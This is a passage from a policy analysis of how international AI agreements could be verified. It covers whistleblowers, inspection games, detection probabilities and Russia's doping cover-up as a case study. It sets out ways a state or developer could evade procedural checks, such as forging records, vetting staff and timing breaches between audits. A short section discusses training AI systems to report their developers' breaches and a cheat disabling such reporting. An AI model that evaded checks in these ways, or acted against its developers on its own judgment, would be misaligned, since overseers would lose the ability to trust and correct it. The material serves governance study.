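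The original paper also had a mathematical error, which Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed. The error affects only groups whose size changes over time, so it doesn't change the numbers here.

The assumption that people act independently probably causes a larger error. Colleagues share a workplace, a government and a sense of what happens to people who talk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that morale at the secret project is so bad that 1% of the staff would leak each year, and a 90% chance that nobody would ever leak. The average p is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak among 300 people falls from 45% to 10%. With 30 people it falls only from 6% to 4.5%. Having more witnesses therefore raises the chance of a leak by much less if they tend to stay silent together.

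A cheat can also lower p directly by vetting, monitoring and intimidating its staff. Cutting p from 0.1% to 0.01% among 300 people reduces the chance of a leak to 6%, the same as cutting the group to 30 and leaving p at 0.1%. But keeping the group to 30 leaves only 30 people to do the secret work.

For unproven procedures, the useful figure is the number of witnesses the clause adds. Suppose 30 people would know that a new model had a dangerous ability, and required tests bring another 40 into contact with it. If p, each person's yearly chance of leaking, is 0.1%, the chance of a leak over two years rises from 6% to 13%, and the chance of one that someone believes in time rises from 2% to about 4%. The clause adds no witnesses at a hidden site, because a party that was cheating wouldn't send testers there.

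According to Hagen, the person who spoke up in each of Grimes's three cases hadn't taken part in the wrongdoing. Each worked for the institution or one of its contractors and discovered what was happening. A cheating party therefore has to worry that uninvolved workers, as well as its accomplices, will report it. Outside testers may be the most useful witnesses a clause can add, because they owe the developer less loyalty.

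### Why people report and what happens to them

Beri and Baker collected the evidence on whistleblowers that is closest to AI policy. Baker also led the work on the six layers of verification, so the whistleblower evidence isn't independent support for that work. The two researchers drew 30 cases at random from the public lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit, and by Wikipedia. The cases began between 1978 and 2020, and most took place in the United States. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and press reports, and recorded 58 features.

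At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. Moral motives were the most common, but at least a third also seem to have had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Money could matter more than that figure suggests, since only four of them used a legal route that might have paid a reward. Common deterrents included fear of retaliation, pressure from colleagues and doubt that anyone would act on a report.

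Many of the fears were justified. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least 13% received death threats. Speaking up damaged the careers of about half. These results probably understate what an AI engineer would face under a treaty, because most of the whistleblowers lived in a democracy with a free press. The insiders who exposed Russia's doping programme and the Soviet Union's germ weapons told their stories after leaving the country.

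Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their own organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to an outsider. Whitehurst, for example, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI over about five years before he exposed the problem. At least two-thirds first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but getting a result often took much longer. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuing and its end date is known, the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. A cheat that wants a three-month lead in AI could have gained and used that lead long before then.

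The study includes only people who eventually succeeded, not those whom nobody believed or who kept quiet, so it can't show how often reports fail. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. The other tips weren't necessarily false, since many would have concerned minor matters or led to no penalty, and awards can come years after a tip. Still, a reporting office has a lot of sorting to do, and critics quoted by Beri and Baker say the SEC has only 30 to 50 staff for it.

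Under a treaty, rival intelligence services could send false tips to provoke inspections or waste the verifier's time, which would make it harder to sort good tips from bad. But a tip about a specific procedure is quick to test. If someone reports that the second round of tests never happened, the verifier can ask for the answers and re-run some of them, whereas a vague warning that a model is dangerous might take months to investigate.

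### Reporting to a foreign inspector

International proposals are meant to reach staff whose own government may be responsible for the breach. The table lists the main proposals, from Baker and colleagues and from Scher, and the ways a state could thwart them.

| Measure | How it would help | How a state could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular private meetings | Staff can talk without drawing attention, because everyone relevant attends | Send only loyal or coached staff, and leave out those who know |
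| Rewards | Money makes up for a lost career | Treat payment as proof of spying, or seize it |
| Asylum | The witness has somewhere safe to go | Take passports away, or keep the family at home |
| Formal interviews | Staff who don't mean to reveal anything may contradict each other | Rehearse the answers, or insist on having an official in the room |

The private meetings are the most developed idea. Baker and colleagues would have developers send relevant staff at set intervals to a nearby building that the verifier secures, because a phone call or encrypted message is little use to someone whose computer the state controls or whose home it watches. All visits would be the same length, so that a long one wouldn't give a whistleblower away. To protect commercial secrets, the two sides would agree beforehand on what the verifier may ask.

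A developer might send impostors or leave people out. The verifier could compare the list of visitors with published papers and social media, test whether each visitor knows what their job requires, and check whether the team is a plausible size for its work. Any impostor could also reveal the deception. But if the state has confined the secret to a few loyal people, they can all attend and lie. Baker and colleagues don't claim their measures would overcome a serious effort of that kind.

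Regular meetings have another advantage over a hotline. If an engineer who has attended every three months stops coming, the verifier can ask to see her. Her absence wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, but being able to ask about it would make it harder for a state to punish a suspected whistleblower quietly.

Whistleblower rewards are hard to fund under a treaty. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and according to Scher it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Beri and Baker suggest a larger share for AI, where careers are lucrative. But California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, and 30% of that is only $300,000, while the hypothetical developer's skilled staff cost $1 million each a year. When a state breaks a treaty, there may be no fine to share. Member states would have to pay into a fund in advance, and the fund would have to pay out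 only after an accusation is independently confirmed, so that nobody profits from a false one.

Scher would extend asylum to a whistleblower's family, which addresses the most obvious threat a state could make. But asylum only helps people who can leave, and a state that fears leaks could forbid staff on secret projects to travel. The verifier might notice such a ban if it applied only to a few researchers.

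Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee interviews to prevent abuse, but a researcher who fears her government is unlikely to talk in front of its official. Lie detectors wouldn't solve the problem. Although the CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, scientists have not established that these work as a screening tool.

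### Legal protection in the United States, Europe and China

US law protects whistleblowers unevenly. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers government employees, and more than fifty other federal laws contain their own protections, some of them for company staff, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for instance, covers people who report corporate fraud. California's SB 53 comes closest to what an AI treaty would need. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, including when they report that a developer has broken SB 53. The electrician at the hidden data centre would not be in that group.

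Companies' own policies don't always fill the gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's framework that let any employee raise concerns about violations but promised neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

The European Union has broader protections for whistleblowers. Its 2019 directive bans retaliation and covers contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and the EU's AI Act applies the directive to people who report breaches of the Act. But member states keep control of national security and classified information, so the directive might not cover a secret military project.

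China also encourages some insiders to report. In 2019 its State Council, the central government's cabinet, told regulators to set up whistleblower systems with large rewards and strict protection for people who expose serious violations. But these whistleblowers are meant to report to Chinese authorities. China's Counter-Espionage Law, expanded in 2023, covers passing on documents and data that bear on national security, even if they are not formally secret. An engineer who described a frontier model to a foreign inspector could face prosecution under it.

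The same difficulty exists in all three places, though the risk to the individual differs greatly. Each legal system mainly protects people who report to its own authorities, and when the state orders the breach, those authorities are on the cheat's side. An American who gave a foreign government classified details of a national AI project could also go to prison. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay about secret projects to build human-level AI, argues that companies would have good reason to tell the US president about such a project. It predicts that the president would then see a whistleblower as a traitor, and that the White House could help to suppress or discredit the report.

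A treaty would therefore have to require each state to make it legal for staff to tell the verifier certain things. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree on what a witness may reveal, such as a general description of the breach, and bar witnesses from handing over code or model weights. A state that intended to cheat could pass such a law and ignore it. Still, the law would let staff at an honest developer talk to inspectors safely, and a state that refused to pass it would give its partners an early reason for doubt.

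### When AI does more of the work

All of these estimates depend on people doing the research. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide matter to frontier AI development. He expects AI systems to take over much of their work within several years, and perhaps all of it by the time an agreement takes effect. From then on, a cheater would need compute but few or no researchers.

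That would remove the main disadvantage of a small conspiracy. Today a cheat that tells only 30 people gets 30 people's work, but with capable AI those 30 might do the work of 300, and the chance of a leak would still be 6%. If ten people were enough, the chance would be 2%. The essay on secret projects predicts that a few dozen people will judge whether the most advanced systems can be trusted, and that a similarly small group of company leaders and officials will make the decisions.

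Baker and colleagues expect that people will still lead the organisations, build and maintain data centres, and perhaps oversee AI systems in use, so some witnesses would remain. These people are better placed to expose a hidden building than a hidden test result. An electrician can report an undeclared site but could not know that the model inside failed a test. As researchers leave the process, insiders may become more useful for compute accounting and less useful for procedural checks.

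A clause could counter this by requiring people to carry out certain steps. If an agreement required 20 named specialists to test each model in person, there would be at least 20 witnesses, however much of the other work was automated. The requirement would slow an honest developer down a little, and the testing might add nothing to safety. But the specialists would see each declared model and its results, unless the developer showed them a different model.

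Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI whistleblowers. An agreement could require developers to train their AI engineers to refuse to help with a breach and to report it. A developer could skip or undo this training, but the people who did so would know about the breach and might report it.

Copies of an AI system would be poor substitutes for human witnesses in one respect, because they are not independent. If a cheat finds a way to stop one copy from reporting, the same method will probably work on the others, so a thousand copies may be little more useful than one. An AI system willing to report cheating also could not reach the verifier from a hidden site with no outside connection.

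False alarms would be a problem even at honest developers. Suppose a developer's AI systems carry out 10,000 tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 leads to a mistaken report of a breach. The verifier would receive a false report about every ten days from that developer alone. It could check each report against the logs, which it can't do with a human witness's memory, but it would need the developer's permission to see them.

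There is also no agreement about whom an AI system should obey when its developer and the law conflict. The essay on secret projects lists this among the questions a small group of insiders would have to settle, along with whether an AI system should alert the public or the government if it believes its instructions are corrupt. Training an AI system to report breaches would itself be an unproven procedure, and a verifier would have to check that the developer had carried it out.

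## Combining costs and detection into one estimate

Forging records, running a hidden site and silencing staff each cost a cheat some months of progress and leave some chance of discovery. A cheat has reason to comply when the concealment cost C, plus the detection probability P times the loss L that follows discovery, exceeds the gain G. The detection probability that a verifier needs is therefore

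P = (G − C) / L

A developer that would gain four months, spend one on secrecy and lose twelve if others found out has reason to comply once P exceeds (4 − 1)/12, or 25%. L includes the gain if the cheat would lose that too on discovery, for instance because other states made it delete a hidden model. All four quantities are the cheat's own estimates, so a check has no effect on a government's decision if the government doesn't know about it or expects to fool it, however well the check works.

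Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. In the paper's illustrative figures, a country gets 2.5 from keeping the pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other doesn't answer, and 1.0 if the other finds out in time and the race resumes. An unanswered advance therefore gains 0.7 over keeping the pause, but timely detection lowers the payoff from the advance by 2.2, so a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, removes the reason to try it.

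Gan notes that at that threshold, a country that tried to cheat anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. A verifier that monitors only enough to reach the threshold has little protection against a government that miscalculates.

### A company and a state under the same checks

Suppose the invented developer's tests find a dangerous capability, and the agreement would then hold the model back for four months. The developer could avoid that delay by hiding the result. If it were caught, it would lose twelve months, because other states would stop selling it chips.

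If the clause is in force but nobody checks it, the developer mainly has to hide the result from foreign intelligence services and journalists. The concealment cost of half a month and the 15% chance that they find out are both guesses. The total is 0.5 + 0.15 × 12, or 2.3 months, so the developer hides the result.

Procedural checks add two channels of discovery. A sample of 100 records has a 33% chance of exposing a forgery if the verifier recognises one false record in five. There is also a 15% chance that one of 300 staff who know will talk and persuade someone. The company escapes detection only if all three channels fail, so P is 1 − (0.85 × 0.67 × 0.85), or 52%. Forging records and coaching staff raise its concealment cost to one month. The total expected cost of hiding the result is now 7.2 months, so the company reports it.

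A state that runs its own laboratory can do better. If it tells only 30 vetted people, the chance of a leak that someone believes drops to 2%. If its forgeries are so good that the verifier recognises only one in fifty, the sample has a 4% chance of exposing them. The combined chance of detection across the three channels is then 20%, the total is 3.4 months, and the state hides the result.

| Case (G = 4 throughout) | C | P | L | C + P × L | P needed | Outcome |
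|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the procedure | 0.5 | 15% | 12 | 2.3 | 29% | Cheats |
| Company under checks | 1 | 52% | 12 | 7.2 | 25% | Complies |
| State under checks | 1 | 20% | 12 | 3.4 | 25% | Cheats |
| State, if secrecy costs more | 2 | 20% | 12 | 4.4 | 17% | Complies |
| Company, if the loss is small | 1 | 52% | 3 | 2.5 | 100% | Cheats |
| State, if the loss is small and secrecy costs more | 2 | 20% | 3 | 2.6 | 67% | Cheats |

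The state's decision depends on how much secrecy delays its work. If confining the work to 30 people delays it by two months instead of one, the state does better to comply. For a large state with plenty of loyal experts, a one-month delay is more likely.

If discovery sets a company back only three months, a higher chance of detection can't by itself make cheating a net loss. A company that spends one month on concealment and is certain to be caught loses four months in total, exactly what it gains by cheating.

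### How much the checks add

Satellites, spies and reporters would be watching with or without inspections, so their 15% detection probability shouldn't be counted as an effect of the procedural checks. The checks raise the company's total from 2.3 months to 7.2, an increase of 4.9. They raise the state's total by only 1.1 months, about half from the higher concealment cost and half from the five extra points of detection probability.

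Even these figures overstate the effect of the checks, because some insiders would have talked anyway. If all 300 staff knew about the dangerous capability, any of them could tell a journalist without waiting for an inspector. Counting the whole 15% from insiders as existing monitoring gives a starting P of 28% and a starting total of 3.8 months. The checks then add 3.4 months, and the company was already close to complying without them. The checks probably add between 3.4 and 4.9 months, since some witnesses will find it easier to speak when there is a written rule and a verifier they can report to.

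Multiplying the three chances of escape also assumes that the channels are independent. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent", and a power meter and a whistleblower fail for different reasons. But all the channels in the example work badly against a well-organised cheat. A security service that can vet 30 people can probably also hire good forgers and learn what foreign satellites can see.

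In the worst case, the weaker channels catch only cheats that the strongest would have caught anyway, so P is no higher than the strongest channel's chance of detection. In the best case, no two channels catch the same cheat, and P is the sum of their chances.

| Case | Complete overlap | Independent | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | P = 33%, total 5.0 | P = 52%, total 7.2 | P = 63%, total 8.6 |
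| State, C = 1 | P = 15%, total 2.8 | P = 20%, total 3.4 | P = 21%, total 3.5 |
| State, C = 2 | P = 15%, total 3.8 | P = 20%, total 4.4 | P = 21%, total 4.5 |

The company complies and the state with a low concealment cost cheats, no matter how much the detection channels overlap. The state that spends two months on secrecy complies if the channels are independent and cheats if they overlap completely, so we can't confidently predict its choice without knowing the overlap.

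The 33% and 4% figures also assume that the verifier can inspect the false records. A state that moves the model to a hidden site has few declared records to forge, and its risk of detection comes from chip counting instead. An estimate for a real agreement would need a total for each way of cheating and would use the lowest, because a state can choose how to cheat.

### When the verifier also has a choice

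How much a verifier checks depends on how much cheating it expects. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game, and the US arms control agency commissioned studies of it in the early 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) explains it using the example of ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport.

Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine for travelling without one is €60, and checking a passenger costs €1.50. If inspectors check more than one passenger in 20, a calculating passenger buys a ticket. The operator then collects no fines, so it cuts the number of inspectors. If they check fewer than one in 20, calculating passengers stop paying, and hiring more inspectors becomes worthwhile. There is one balance point, where inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% travel without paying. Neither side then gains by changing, and the fines just cover the checks.

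In practice, Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors recovered only about half of their cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them. A treaty verifier with predictable visits would have the same problem.

The decision rule treats P as fixed, but in the inspection game successful deterrence eventually lowers it. If procedural checks work, the verifier finds nothing year after year, and the governments that fund it start to question the expense. Once they cut its budget, P falls and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

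Heavier penalties don't necessarily solve this. If L rises from 12 months to 24, the verifier needs only half the detection probability and can check less. In the simplest version of the game, the amount of cheating doesn't depend on the cheat's penalty, only on the inspector's costs and benefits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the game to the oversight of AI systems, calls this the "paradox of penalties". In laboratory experiments, inspectors do check less when punishment is heavier, but offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts.

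In the inspection game, the rate of cheating is roughly the cost of a check divided by what the inspector gains from catching a breach. A government that doubts a procedure's value gains little from catching someone who skipped it, so it has little reason to keep checking, and cheating on unproven procedures should be more common.

One remedy is for the verifier to commit in advance. In one version of the game that Avenhaus describes, false alarms occur, the inspector decides only whether to check, and full compliance is not a stable outcome. If the inspector instead always checks, and credibly announces beforehand how many false alarms it will accept to catch real breaches, the inspected state gains nothing by cheating. A treaty could come close to this commitment by fixing the number of inspections and paying for them several years ahead.

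### Whether a state wants to cheat at all

The example assumes that a state would like to cheat if it could get away with it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute this for a race to artificial superintelligence. They argue that such a race could bring war or loss of control over the AI, and that even the winner's political system could collapse as a few people gained enormous power. Each state would therefore prefer restraint as long as the other showed it, and would race only if it expected the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

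Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other is doing the same. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

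Gan assumes the opposite, that each country would most like to advance while the other pauses. Which assumption fits depends on how frightened the governments are and what the breach is. A government might agree that a race to superintelligence would be suicidal and still believe that hiding one test result would gain it four months at little risk. The trust dilemma therefore describes an agreement to stop better than it describes a clause about safety procedures.

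If states cheat mainly because they fear the other side, however, the checks can also reassure an honest state that its rival is honest. How well they do this depends on how much a clean report reveals.

### What a clean report and an alarm reveal

Suppose other states think there is a 20% chance that a government is cheating. Suppose also that the verifier detects a cheating state 20% of the time, as in the example of the state with 30 vetted people, and raises a false alarm about an honest state 5% of the time.

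Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update the probability of cheating after a verifier's report. Out of 100 such governments, 20 are cheating. The verifier catches 4 of them and clears 16. Of the 80 honest governments, it wrongly accuses 4 and clears 76. So 16 of the 92 cleared governments (17%) are cheating, as are 4 of the 8 accused governments (50%).

A clean report therefore lowers suspicion only from 20% to 17%. With a detection probability of 52%, as for the company, it would lower suspicion to 11%, and an alarm would raise it to 72%. If each year's check were independent, five clean reports in a row at the weaker detection rate would lower suspicion to about 10%. But a state that has fooled the verifier once will probably fool it the same way every year, in which case the fifth report adds almost nothing.

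A 20% suspicion that a developer is carrying out the safety procedures without real effort stays at 20% no matter how many clean reports the verifier issues, because such a developer passes the check as often as an honest one.

Clean reports may reassure governments more than they should. Suppose that, after several of them, a rival moves intelligence staff to other work, and the chance that existing monitoring exposes the state falls from 15% to 5%. The three channels together now give P of 11%, less than the 15% when nobody was checking the procedure. The state's total falls from 3.4 months back to 2.3, where it started, so the checks have added expense without raising the total. If concealment had not become slightly harder, the agreement would have made cheating more attractive.

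False alarms also weaken deterrence. If other states punish every alarm as though it were proof, an honest state runs a 5% risk of losing twelve months, an expected loss of 0.6 months. This makes honesty less attractive, so the deterrent effect depends on the difference between a cheater's 20% risk of punishment and an honest state's 5% risk. For the state that spends two months on secrecy, the net expected loss from cheating falls from 4.4 to 3.8 months, which makes cheating worthwhile again.

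The verifier can reduce this cost by treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues propose a series of responses, beginning with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. After that, the verifier could demand more intrusive checks, ask for a temporary pause of some computing clusters, or impose a partial penalty. Most false alarms about a missing procedural record should be resolved at the first step, since an honest developer would usually have the test answers.

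### After detection

Detection deters cheating only if unpleasant consequences follow. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US arms control agency, made this point in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), and in "After Detection—What?", a Foreign Affairs article of January 1961. He argued that a state planning a breach also plans how to discourage, evade or absorb the response.

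Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sets out the responses Iklé considered. Iklé thought world opinion would do little, because the public's memory is short. Economic and political sanctions would impress cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. That left military measures. He divided these into restorative measures, which put the injured country where it would have been without the treaty, and punitive measures, which go further.

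Restorative measures are a weak deterrent because they leave the cheat no worse off than if there had been no agreement. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the invented example, a response that only cancelled the cheat's advantage would make L equal to G, four months. The company's total would then be 3.1 months, and it would cheat. With a concealment cost of one month, the verifier would need a detection probability above 75% to deter it. Punitive measures could make L much larger, but the injured country would itself have to bear a heavier defence burden and risk a faster arms race, and potential cheats must believe that it would do so.

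Unproven procedures make the problem worse. Roberts observes that states have shown little interest in punishing breaches that don't threaten them. In the 1990s, Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear breach, and East Asian countries took little in Iraq's. Few governments would give up trade to punish a developer for skipping a step that hasn't been shown to work. The checks may raise P by producing excellent evidence of such a breach, while L stays close to zero. Governments would react much more strongly if a developer hid a result showing that its model helps people build weapons.

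The literature on AI verification covers responses to a breach less than it covers sensors and chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to find hidden AI hardware, doesn't analyze what happens after detection and lists this as a limitation. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, including sanctions, export controls, breaching the agreement in return, withdrawing security guarantees or shared AI benefits, and cyber or military attacks. They note that all of these also harm the states that use them. A government could also blame a company for the breach, so they propose requiring governments to report breaches on their territory, which would make a government that stays silent look complicit.

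Some of these penalties are already in place. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it can't deter a Chinese breach by threatening to start. An agreement that relaxed the restrictions would let the United States threaten to reimpose them.

A state may also lack a reason to carry out its threat. In Gan's model, the punishment is that the injured country resumes its own AI development. In the main example this is worth doing, because the strategic position it recovers is worth 1.2 and the extra cost and danger come to 0.8. The calculation changes under the higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, which Gan drew on. In that scenario, a race that starts immediately has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a 36-month pause that both sides keep. The injured country would rather stay paused than race, and the cheating country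 knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, when racing is survivable enough for the injured country to carry it out.

Fear may make governments more willing to use sanctions or air strikes, as MIRI's researchers expect. But when the only punishment for cheating is to rejoin a dangerous race, a government's threat to do so is less convincing the more it fears that race.

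### Finding out in time

P counts only discoveries that come early enough to matter, and how early that is depends on the cheat. A company that gained four months in 2027 can still be fined or lose its licences in 2030. A state that used its four months to gain a lasting military advantage might be beyond punishment by then.

Annual audits can look much more effective than they are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a study of data protection rules, gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. One audit has a 32% chance of catching a given fault, and three yearly audits have a 69% chance. But a cheat that needs four months can start the day after an audit and finish before the next.

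The invented company's 52% shrinks for the same reason. The 15% chance of a leak that is believed was for two years of secrecy, and over four months it falls to about 3%. If the company also times its breach to fall between annual inspections, sampling its records adds nothing to the chance of detection. Even if other monitoring keeps its full 15% chance of catching the breach, P is only 18% and the total is 3.1 months, so the company cheats. This assumes that a later discovery would not hurt the company, which is too pessimistic for most companies.

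Extra inspections during the year can make up for this. In a model that Avenhaus describes, a cheat's gain grows steadily until someone finds the breach, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds it. Suppose the gain would reach four months by then. Without other inspections, the penalty has to exceed four months to deter the cheat. One reliable inspection halfway through the year lowers this threshold to two months. If the extra inspection finds only half of all breaches, the best time for it is a third of the way through the year, and the penalty has to exceed about 2.7 months.

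Under an agreement to pause AI development, detecting a violation and responding to it must together take less time than the violator needs to catch up, and that time shrinks as the pause continues. Gan considers a country that is six months behind the leader and secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused. At the start of the pause it needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of pause it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because both countries have kept adding chips even though their models haven't improved. A rule that inspectors must find any breach within a year would therefore be too slow after a year of pause, even if it was adequate at the start.

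The deadline is even tighter between near equals. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building compliance checks into AI hardware, describes the other extreme, in which almost instantaneous verification would leave a cheater perhaps only hours to complete its decisive move.

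A verifier can time its inspections of safety tests, because a developer has to run the tests before release and the verifier knows roughly when that will be. If it samples the records in the weeks before each release instead of once a year, the company can no longer cheat between inspections. The sample again has a 33% chance of catching the company, which raises P from 18% to 45% and the total from 3.1 months to 6.4, with no increase in the number of records checked. This would make little difference to the state with 30 vetted people, because a sample has only a 4% chance of exposing its forgeries, whenever it is taken.

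## Testing the estimate against states that cheated

In the invented example, a state keeps its secret among 30 vetted people, and a verifier recognises only one in fifty of its forgeries. Both figures are guesses, but real states have cheated on agreements, and investigators have worked out roughly how many people some of them needed, how long the secret lasted and what happened afterwards. Russia's doping scheme is the closest parallel to a safety-procedure clause, because Russia had to get round a required procedure that left sealed samples and laboratory records for outsiders to check.

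### How Russia beat the drug tests

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules for drug testing in international sport, and national agencies and laboratories carry out the tests. Officials split each athlete's urine between two bottles. The laboratory tests the A bottle, and the B bottle stays sealed under a supposedly tamper-proof cap for testing if there is a dispute. The laboratory enters each result in its own database and in WADA's. In Russia, the national agency, RUSADA, collected samples, and the country's only WADA-approved laboratory, in Moscow, analysed them.

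To hide a failed test completely, Russia had to make the sealed bottle and both databases consistent. It began with the databases. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), a ruling on a later part of the affair, summarises how investigators think this worked. If an A bottle looked suspicious, a go-between learned from RUSADA whose it was and told a deputy sports minister, who decided whether to protect the athlete. If he chose to, the laboratory stopped its analysis, reported a negative result to WADA and changed its own database to match.

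In *The Independent Person 2nd Report*, McLaren (2016), a Canadian law professor whom WADA had appointed to investigate, dated the start of this practice to late 2011. He thought Russia's poor results at the 2010 Winter Olympics had prompted it. Over the next three years WADA tightened its checks several times, and Russia found a way round each change.

| Date | New check | Russia's response |
|---|---|---|
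| January 2012 | Laboratories must report every result to WADA's database | The laboratory reported false negatives |
| September 2012 | WADA asks for both bottles of 67 stored samples | The laboratory tampered with ten A bottles but couldn't open the B bottles |
| January 2014 | Laboratories must also report each athlete's steroid profile | The laboratory falsified profiles or left them out |
| December 2014 | WADA makes an unannounced visit and seizes over 3,500 samples | Security officers opened B bottles to replace suspect samples |

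The caps were the hardest obstacle. Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) first opened a B bottle in February 2013, about five months after WADA's request for the 67 samples had caught the laboratory unprepared. The FSB could also close the bottle again without leaving marks that an untrained eye would notice. Russia tried the method at two sports events that summer, then used it at the 2014 Winter Olympics, which it hosted in Sochi and where it finished top of the medal table. Officials had collected clean urine from chosen athletes before the Games, and at night staff swapped it for the urine in those athletes' bottles.

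McLaren concluded that the sports ministry directed the scheme, with help from the FSB, RUSADA, the laboratories and the centre that prepared the national teams. He found that over 1,000 athletes took part or benefited between 2011 and 2015, and that the laboratory had reported more than 500 suspicious results as negative. The athletes came from more than 30 sports (Phillips, 2016, *Russian doping conspiracy benefited over 1,000 competitors*). Many of them may not have known how the state was protecting them, but McLaren identified 246 who might have taken part knowingly.

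The testing system also helped Russia to cheat. Before major events, the Moscow laboratory privately tested athletes to see whether they were still likely to fail. Its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, published respected research on detecting steroids while developing a drug cocktail that tests would struggle to detect. An AI developer can likewise run a required test in private before the verifier sees any result, and the staff who understand the test best are best able to defeat it.

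### What exposed the doping scheme

Vitaly Stepanov, a former RUSADA employee, had been writing to WADA about Russian doping since 2010. WADA couldn't run its own investigations inside a country until 2015, and little came of his letters. He and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, took their evidence to German television, which broadcast it in December 2014. In November 2015, a WADA commission confirmed widespread cheating in athletics. WADA then declared RUSADA in breach of the rules and suspended the laboratory's approval.

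The commission did not uncover the bottle-swapping at Sochi. It became public in May 2016, after Rodchenkov had moved to the United States and described it to *The New York Times*. WADA appointed McLaren to check his account.

Because many witnesses were too afraid to talk, McLaren looked for physical evidence. A tool-mark expert confirmed that someone could open the bottles and that this left fine scratches inside the cap. McLaren's team then examined 26 samples from a list of those Rodchenkov knew to be suspect. The caps of 25 had scratches, and nobody had needed to open the other one. Ten of the samples contained DNA inconsistent with the athletes' own. Two samples from Sochi's women's ice hockey tournament contained male DNA, and others contained more salt than a healthy person's urine can.

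In the sampling formula, q (the chance of recognising a false record on inspection) was close to zero for the swapped samples while the scheme was running, but close to one once investigators knew what to look for. All the forgeries relied on the same method, so a single discovery exposed nearly all of them. Delay helped the verifier because the bottles still existed, as it did with samples from the 2012 London Olympics. No Russian tested positive at those Games, but by the end of 2016 eleven had failed International Olympic Committee (IOC) retests of stored samples.

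The evidence was stronger against the system than against individuals. McLaren said he had not assessed whether he could prove a case against any particular athlete. In 2018 the sports court cleared 28 Russians whom the IOC had punished over Sochi, because it found the evidence against them insufficient.

### Altered data and a two-year penalty

WADA wanted the Moscow laboratory's database to pursue individual cases. For years Russia refused to hand it over, saying the laboratory's records and samples were evidence in a criminal investigation. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy, and WADA announced the next month that it had one. In September 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA on condition that WADA receive the authentic original by the end of the year.

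WADA's experts copied 23 terabytes of data in January 2019, but someone had altered it. The Court of Arbitration for Sport found that in December and January, users of the laboratory's computers had deleted hundreds of backups and thousands of files, wiped traces of what they had done, and changed results. Some of this happened while WADA's team was in the building. The users had also changed old messages between staff to suggest that Rodchenkov had been running a private extortion racket.

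The experts found several signs of tampering. One computer's clock showed 1 August 2019 because someone trying to restore the date had confused 8 January with 1 August. Russian specialists said that the administrator had deleted backups to free space, but 93% of the disk was already free. The experts also recovered enough deleted files to prove the tampering without the whistleblower's copy. That copy then helped them confirm which messages were false.

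RUSADA (2021) called the court's findings flawed and one-sided, and said it had never had access to the data. The court hadn't accused RUSADA of altering anything, but held it responsible because otherwise any government could interfere with the tests and leave its national agency to plead innocence. RUSADA's director, Yuri Ganus, had written in 2019 that "we were betrayed" by those responsible for resolving the crisis. He lost his job in 2020 after an audit alleged financial irregularities, which he denied.

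WADA asked for a four-year penalty, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport imposed two years from 17 December 2020. Russia's flag could not appear at the Olympics or world championships, and RUSADA had to pay a fine of 10% of its 2019 income or $100,000, whichever was lower. Russian athletes could still compete as neutrals, and they won 71 medals at the Tokyo Olympics in 2021.

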